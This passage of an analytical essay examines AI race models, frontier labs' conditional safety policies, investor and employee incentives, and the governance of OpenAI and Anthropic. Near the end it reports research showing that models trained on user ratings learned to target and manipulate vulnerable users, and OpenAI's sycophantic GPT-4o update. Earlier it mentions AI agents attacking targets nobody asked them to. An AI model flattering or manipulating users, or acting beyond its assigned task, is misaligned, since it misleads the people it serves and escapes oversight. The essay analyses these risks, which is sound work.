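Competition can also make firms hold back products when they would jointly do better by releasing them. This happens when a firm can learn from a rival's release whether its own product is safe.

Suppose the risks are identical (ρ is 1), the chance that the products are unsafe is 59 percent, and tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe products. Suppose also that L and δ are both 1 and that a first mover keeps 60 percent of the later market. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.07, while its rival expects 0.16 from waiting and following only if the product is safe. If neither releases early, each expects 0.10. So neither wants to go first, although one early release would raise their combined expected earnings from 0.20 to 0.23.

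This is bad for the firms but may be good for bystanders. If consumers gain 2 from a safe product, early release benefits society only when the harm from an unsafe one is below about 3.3. When the harm is greater, the public is safer because each firm is reluctant to release early and let its rival learn from the result.

Choi and colleagues also vary the risk while keeping L and δ at 1. For a given head start, the firms race when the risk is only just high enough that they would jointly prefer to wait. At higher risk, they wait too much instead. At very high risk, no firm releases early, with or without competition. Better tests do not reliably fix either problem, and in some cases they make a race more likely, because a firm with a good test of its own has little to learn from letting its rival go first.

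### Racing toward a shared disaster

In the two-firm model, a firm bears a loss only when its own product fails. But a catastrophe caused by very powerful AI could ruin every developer, including the careful ones. This risk might seem enough to make them all slow down.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued in 2016 that intense competition makes companies or states give up safety for speed in a "race to the precipice", according to the summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a similar model in which precautions slow a firm down and the winner may cause a disaster if it took too few. How much firms neglect precautions depends heavily on "enmity", the model's term for how much a firm minds losing to a rival that builds the technology safely. A firm with no enmity is equally happy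 whoever wins, so it has no reason to skip precautions, while a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster for a firm with complete enmity.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to ordinary companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer a safer outcome but each has a reason not to act alone. They expected cooperation to be easier if developers trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does, and if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting the others' caution.

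Askell and colleagues presented this as a pessimistic scenario rather than a forecast. It requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they cited researchers who argue that latecomers do better in many industries because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. They also thought it implausible that companies care only about profit, and warned that treating companies as if they do could make it true.

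In a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the probability of what the researchers call doom but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives.

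In a simple model of a race, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With one equal rival, a firm that becomes 10 percent faster raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative increase of about 5 percent. With nine equal rivals, the same speedup raises its chance from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative increase of about 9 percent. If the danger depends on how careful the winner was, a firm's precautions matter only when it wins. So as the number of rivals grows, speed becomes more valuable relative to safety.

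Once enough firms are competing, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 30 percent chance of doom, in which case each firm loses 300. Even a firm sure to win the race would expect to lose 20, since a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 is worth 70 and a 30 percent chance of losing 300 is an expected loss of 90. A firm that drops out expects to lose 84 if the other four carry on and the chance of doom falls only to 28 percent. By staying in, it expects to lose only 76, because it has a one-in-five chance of the prize if doom is avoided. It therefore keeps racing, although it would lose nothing if every firm stopped. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, says firms race "because other firms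 are racing."

A firm in this position can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone. In the example, a rule that stops all five firms is worth 76 to each. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, another of the economists, says a firm need not be public-spirited to make such a request, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model can't show that a particular company is sincere, and a company that wanted rules to burden its smaller rivals might make the same request.

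The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of firms. More computing power or money per firm always brings AGI sooner. In a small field, where firms expect to gain from AGI, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside development. In a crowded field, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a small field but improve it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That policy would be harmful if the market is not a race of this kind, since competition usually lowers prices and encourages invention.

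*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker result that the prospect of a larger catastrophe deters nobody from deploying early. In its model, a player faces the same risk of catastrophe whenever it deploys, so the risk doesn't affect its decision about timing. This result depends on the assumption that one player's caution doesn't reduce the danger. A firm that can reduce the risk by slowing down has at least some reason to do so.

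The strength of that reason depends on how rivals respond. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts a weaker response. In its calibrated model, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a limit on research, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When the same limit applies to all three labs, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals only partly slow down, and much of the benefit is lost.

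These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not measure a real race. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Li Gan, the economist who built the model, chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would go at that speed. If the assumed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that result.

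In the same model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and hostile groups could read whatever they published. The result still supports Choi and colleagues' point about k, since in both models a race weakens when being first is worth less.

### When safer products win customers

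The race models assume that a cautious firm falls behind its competitors. But for many everyday products, caution may win customers. This explains why competing firms in Tsoy's supply-chain model generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

Each additional sale brings a firm more accidents to pay for. Safety training reduces that cost, so a safer firm can profitably sell more. Some of the extra sales come from its rivals, so they are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole.

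In an example worked out from Tsoy's formulas, two travel agencies use a chatbot and offer similar but not identical services. Each earns $46 million. Safety training would cut an agency's cost per sale from 40 to 35 cents, and the most any customer would pay is a dollar. If only one agency trains, it earns about $13.6 million more before paying for the training, and its rival earns $5 million less. If training costs $10 million, each agency earns more by training, whatever the other does. So both train, and after paying for the training, each earns about $2 million less than if neither had.

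Competition forces the firms' hand, as it does in the race to the bottom, but here it pushes them toward more safety. Customers benefit at shareholders' expense.

The models' results differ because they cover different harms. In Tsoy's model of everyday errors, the firm that makes an error suffers the harm and can buy safety training without missing a launch. In the race models, precautions take time, and a disaster hurts careful and careless firms alike, so a firm gets little credit for preventing one.

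This suggests that competition should improve safety most where customers notice failures and can switch. It should do least to protect people like the woman who lost her mortgage. Because she was not a customer, her loss would affect the bookkeeping firm only if it led to a fine or bad publicity. A company following its incentives could therefore become very careful about errors that annoy its users while taking larger risks with everyone else.

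### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The race models predict that frontier developers will be reluctant to promise restraint that would put them at a disadvantage unless their rivals make the same promise. The developers' published policies fit that prediction fairly well.

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, with rules for the safeguards it would need as its models became more powerful. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, traces the policy's history. In the original version, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers'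 risk management, responded by lowering Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the policy, a company pausing alone would leave frontier development to the developers with the weakest protections.

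Even a lab that cared only about the public, and not about losing money, could choose to race if it believed that its rivals were less careful. The race could therefore continue even if every lab took other people's losses into account, as long as each thought itself the safest. They can't all be right, but none has much reason to find out whether it is wrong.

OpenAI made a similar reservation in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its response to severe risks. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than a promise to match whatever a rival does,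 although OpenAI itself judges whether most of them have been met.

Both policies show that the companies consider their rivals when they write safety rules, but they are weaker evidence that competition caused the changes. Anthropic's escape clause dates from 2023, so the company had already made its restraint depend on others before 2026. It raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pause commitment, and pressure from investors could have led to that decision even without rivals. A company that wants to grow anyway can also cite its rivals as the reason.

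It is also unclear how much changed in practice. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, largely accepted Anthropic's defense. It noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought an honest statement was better than a commitment nobody would keep. But it warned that other companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's and might weaken their commitments too. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, version 3.0 made the existing effect of competition visible but did not increase it.

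### The calls to slow down

By July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking for a slower race. The signers included 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. He also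 wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks of AI worse.

Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call for a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing toward faster development.

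Amodei's plan has the structure that the race models predict. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which need not slow it down much. To limit the rate of progress, the plan relied on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In June, he had already asked for binding regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which would also apply to every company.

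AI companies may also have other reasons to call for a slower race. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, companies might welcome a slower race because it is cheaper. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted that the calls came shortly after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned, so pressure from staff may have contributed. Companies could have these motives and still be sincerely concerned, and the timing alone cannot show which motives led to the calls.

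Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Later in September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* observes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Audits might still make each model safer, but a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before signing.

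Some companies have also slowed down on their own, contrary to what the simplest race model predicts. OpenAI announced a training pause in the autumn, although it was also facing Florida's request for a court order. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research and would delay a large training run by six weeks.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to the training run would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must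 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

So Anthropic has accepted a small delay without waiting for its rivals. By comparison, the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for all frontier developers would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A race would produce about this gap between what the company does alone and what it wants everyone to do, but so would a wish to try out an unfamiliar rule before extending it.

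Amodei believes that competition can also spread caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. New recruits at Anthropic often say they chose the company because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

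This mechanism is plausible and resembles Tsoy's, with employees in place of customers. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from this account. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach notes that similar safety policies at rival labs do not prove that Anthropic influenced them, since pressure from regulators could have led all the labs to adopt such policies.

The strategy may also speed up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. That is a bad exchange if even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. Amodei says the approach still works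 to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up part of its lead without losing all of its influence over how careful its rivals are.

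## What investors expect and who can say no

A company that slows down also has to answer to the people who financed it. Frontier AI costs far more than founders can afford on their own, and most investors expect a return. That expectation could pressure even a company without rivals not to delay.

### Commitments that assume growth

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, added third-quarter results on November 2, and listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. But quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

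Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic owes the money even if a safety problem holds back the models that would earn it.

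Still, Anthropic could afford a pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its operating expenses for about two years with no revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before approving a launch, boards work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and staff pay. Anthropic would easily pass the cash part of that test, so pressure is more likely to come from a falling share price than from unpaid bills.

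OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. By December 1 it still had not listed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but too few investors were interested.

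Reports give different reasons for OpenAI's delayed listing. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, Altman said a listing in 2026 would come at an "ill-advised moment" and mentioned the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both reasons may be true, so the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of money.

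### What a delay costs shareholders and staff

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Suppose investors want to earn 10 percent a year for ten years, receive no dividends, and expect the company to be worth five times its annual revenue at the end. Anthropic would then have to be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years, with annual revenue of about $780 billion, more than 11 times the current level.

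If a safety pause delayed all of this growth by three months, the shares would be worth about 2.4 percent less today, a loss of $35 billion. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime.

Employees would share that loss. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of stock at the offer price, an average of about $44 million each. The three-month pause would cost the average employee about $1 million on paper. An employee who cared only about money would support the pause if it cut the chance of the stock becoming worthless by more than 2.4 percentage points. But eliminating a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, as in Baker's example, would be worth only $4,400 to that employee.

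Outside investors have even less to lose relative to the possible harm. Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that AI could pose existential risks and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet someone who buys a share for $83 can lose at most $83 on it, however much damage the company does.

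These sums cover only money, but many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. The company reportedly asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Its seven founders, each with a stake of about $20 billion, have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. The pledge limits what they can spend on themselves, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still gains from a higher share price.

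Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. Selling makes them less dependent on the share price, but anyone waiting to sell has a reason to hope that bad news comes after they do.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Pay can distort a manager's choices even when the company's owners want safety. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, using a model of a worker with several tasks. If a school pays teachers for high test scores, for example, they may spend more time on test practice and less on teaching pupils to think for themselves, which is harder to measure.

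Suppose a manager at an AI company divides effort between revenue and safety. The company measures revenue well and pays the manager *a* for each unit of effort spent on it. It cannot measure safety effort, but the manager's conscience and reputation make each unit worth 6 to the manager. Work on either task is tiring and makes work on the other more tiring. If R is effort on revenue and S is effort on safety, the manager's total fatigue is ½R² + ½S² + ½RS.

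The manager keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings. For revenue, this means that R + ½S = *a*, and for safety, that S + ½R = 6. Solving the two equations gives the effort in this table:

| Reward for revenue effort (*a*) | Effort on revenue | Effort on safety | Best reward for an owner who values safety effort at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
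| 9 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward rises from 6 to 12, the manager works harder overall but stops all work on safety, even though the manager's conscience is as strong as before.

The last column assumes that each unit of revenue effort is worth 12 to the owner. An owner who values safety effort just as highly should pay the manager only 6 for revenue effort, because a larger reward would draw too much effort away from safety. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be best even when the employer can measure one task well. An owner who bears none of the harm has no reason to pay less, and so will pay the full 12. The liability gap therefore makes the measurement problem worse, because the owners who should reduce the reward for revenue effort have little to gain by doing so.

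Paying managers for safety as well would help if the company could measure safety, but it can learn almost nothing about the risk from a year without a disaster. Such a year is 99.9 percent likely if the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000, and 99.99 percent likely if the chance is one in 10,000. A bonus for completed tests would encourage managers to run many tests, including easy ones.

The share price is a broader measure than revenue because investors also try to anticipate scandals and lawsuits, but it reflects only harm the company would have to pay for.

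The model's prediction reverses if the tasks help each other. When safety work helps a company sell more, as in Tsoy's model of everyday errors, a larger reward for revenue increases effort on both safety and sales.

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. According to its certificate of incorporation, it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" (quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*). In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything more would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary.

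A cap that high would not affect an ordinary success, since someone who invested $10 million could still receive $1 billion. It mattered if OpenAI built something of almost unlimited value, the prize that the race models assume. In that case, investors would have gained nothing from taking more risk to enlarge it.

OpenAI came to see this structure as an obstacle to raising money. According to *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), the charity's position was that it could not achieve its public purpose without more private profit than tax exemption allows. In April 2025, a public letter whose signers included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block a planned restructuring (Weiss, 2026). The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

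In October 2025, after negotiations with both attorneys general, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. The stake can fund a great deal of charity, but it also gives the foundation, which oversees the company, a large financial interest in the share price.

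### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without investors' permission, and on November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

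Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. But the board had also explained very little about why it fired him, and many employees were loyal to him, so the letter does not show how much the money mattered.

The episode was not a clear contest between safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company, the review found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

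The crisis shows that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives little control if the staff can move to a company with enough computers. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, asks whether AI companies that limit their shareholders' power have been "solving for the wrong variable", because the groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do.

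### Anthropic's trust and founder shares

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control differently. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors through a special class of shares with no claim on profits. The seven founders together control another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

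This table compares the two companies, using the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general in October 2025 and Anthropic's 2026 filings:

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders effectively choose three |
| Stop a release | Management, or a safety committee of the Foundation's board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust also deciding in some cases |
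| Sue over the public purpose | The two attorneys general, through their supervision of charities, and shareholders with at least 2 percent of the company | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock |
| Undo the arrangement | The Foundation, with notice to the attorneys general | All seven founders, with a majority of voting shareholders |

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if management considers it safe enough. The committee's independence is harder to judge, because at first nearly the same people sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

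At Anthropic, Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. This extra check is sensible because any company in a race will be tempted by that argument. In other cases, the trust can influence a release only through the directors it elects, who could replace the chief executive. OpenAI's experience suggests that replacing the chief executive would be difficult if the staff disagreed.

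Shareholders' right to sue depends partly on whether the company is listed. Under Delaware law, shareholders can challenge how a public benefit corporation balances its aims if they own at least 2 percent of its stock. Once the company is listed, they need only 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the offer price, Anthropic's listing lowered this threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. But winning would be hard, because directors meet the standard if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The woman who lost her mortgage could not sue under this law unless she owned shares.

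Outside shareholders face a much higher threshold for enforcing the terms of Anthropic's trust. They must together hold 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. Ten percent of all Anthropic's stock would be worth $150 billion, but the real figure is lower because nonvoting shares don't count. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the terms.

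Listing also makes more information public. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) argued that outsiders cannot judge directors' character, so AI companies should disclose as much as listed companies do about ownership, executive pay and major contracts. It noted that Elon Musk had to guess at OpenAI's inner workings when he sued it. Anthropic now has to disclose much of the information the article called for, and OpenAI will have to if it lists.

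The trust's largest weakness is that other people can remove it. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave the example of trustees who want to delay a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests. He said the founders and employees could together neutralize the trustees' control. By the earlier calculation, a three-month delay would cost each of those employees about $1 million.

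The founders must agree unanimously to dissolve the trust, so any one of them could prevent that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that the trust will take over only if enough of them leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not built for AI safety. If so, it might catch a conflict of interest more easily than a flawed argument that a model is safe.

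### Do the structures change what companies do?

Comparing how companies with different legal structures behave is more useful than describing their powers on paper. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study by the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) for the AI Now Institute, compares three developers. Alphabet, which owns Google, is a conventional company. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. OpenAI has changed form twice, which also allows a comparison over time. The study describes each company's legal structure, examines its practices, and considers how anyone could enforce its mission.

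Lévesque finds that all three companies say AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, yet all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque attributes this to the cost of the technology, because developers, whatever their legal form, need outside money to train and run ever more expensive systems.

The comparison can show that these structures have not prevented commercial behavior, but they may still have some effect. Three companies are too few to separate the influence of legal form from that of the founders, the products or the date. All three are also still near the frontier, so the comparison might leave out a developer that fell behind because its structure led it to refuse investors' money.

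"Any tensions" is also too strong. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal may have helped Anthropic's reputation with other customers, but it was an expensive way to do that. So a company can sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue, but this case doesn't show whether the trust or the founders' own convictions led Anthropic to refuse.

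### Must every frontier company maximize profit?

The cost of computing supports a more general argument that good intentions cannot last at the frontier. Developers need capital, and investors will give it to the companies that promise the highest return. A company that gives up profit for safety gets less money, trains weaker models and falls behind. It must then become more commercial or leave the frontier, so eventually only companies that maximize profit remain, whatever their founders wanted.

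OpenAI's history fits this argument, since the company loosened its limits on private gain as it needed more money. A claim in Anthropic's prospectus fits it too. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Amodei has named the same practice as a reason to slow the whole industry.

But investors need only enough profit to make the investment worthwhile, not the highest possible profit. Suppose a company has $100 billion of capital, its investors require a return of 10 percent a year, and it could earn 15 percent by doing only the safety work the law requires. It can spend $5 billion a year on extra safety and still satisfy them. If competition lowers the best available return to 11 percent, it can spend only $1 billion.

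A real company's room for voluntary caution depends on how strong its competition is. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion after telling investors that it must weigh other interests against theirs. The shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors were willing to finance a company with a trust and a public purpose, although they may have expected neither to cost them much. But Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If such cuts continue, the company will have less room for voluntary caution.

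Founder control gives a company some protection from impatient investors too. Investors who dislike a delay at Anthropic cannot outvote the founders on most matters, but they can sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' stock and makes it more expensive to raise money. Founder control also allows a founder who is determined to win the race to ignore cautious shareholders.

The law also doesn't force directors to take every opportunity for profit. Even in an ordinary company, courts rarely second-guess a decision to delay a product, because directors can say that caution protects long-term profits. A public benefit corporation has a clearer advantage when someone offers to buy it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. ABC News' *Anthropic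 promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. But such directors don't have to give up profit, and a public benefit is much harder to measure than profit.

Caution may also be profitable if customers prefer safer products. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts this is a reliable defense. She told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI may reconsider some of their models' restrictions as they compete with open Chinese models that answer almost anything.

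Anthropic may soon face a decision that tests these replies. The company warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI itself. Rijo reports that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Keeping that promise could mean slowing research that Anthropic describes in the prospectus as essential to its business.

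## Products designed to hold attention

A manager may neglect safety because the employer can measure revenue but not caution. Companies have a similar problem with their customers. They can count thumbs-up ratings, return visits and minutes of use, but they can't easily tell whether a chatbot has made someone wiser or lonelier. A company that adjusts its product to improve these numbers can harm the people who chose to use it.

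How much a company gains from its customers' time depends on how it charges them. Under a flat subscription, each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue, so the company mainly wants customers to renew. A company that sells advertisements or in-app purchases earns more the longer people stay. ChatGPT has relied mostly on subscriptions, though OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026. Even a subscription business has some reason to encourage regular use, because people seldom cancel a service they use every day.

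### From ratings to behavior

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings can shape a chatbot. After training a model on examples of good answers, OpenAI has it write answers to many prompts and scores them with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

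Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. The chatbot could point out the flaws or praise the plan. Signals for accuracy and helpfulness give the candid answer 8 and the flattering one 6, but users give them 5 and 9. The total depends on how much weight user ratings carry:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
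| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

When ratings have a weight of 20 percent, training favors the candid answer. Suppose two teams each propose adding ten points to that weight. Each change looks harmless when tested alone, because training still favors the candid answer at 30 percent. Together, the changes raise the weight to 40 percent and training favors the flattering answer, although nobody asked for flattery.

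An average can also hide harm to a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behavior. The result shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how often this happens in commercial products.

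### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models at the time, to ChatGPT's users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

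By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and the episode was over in less than a week.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

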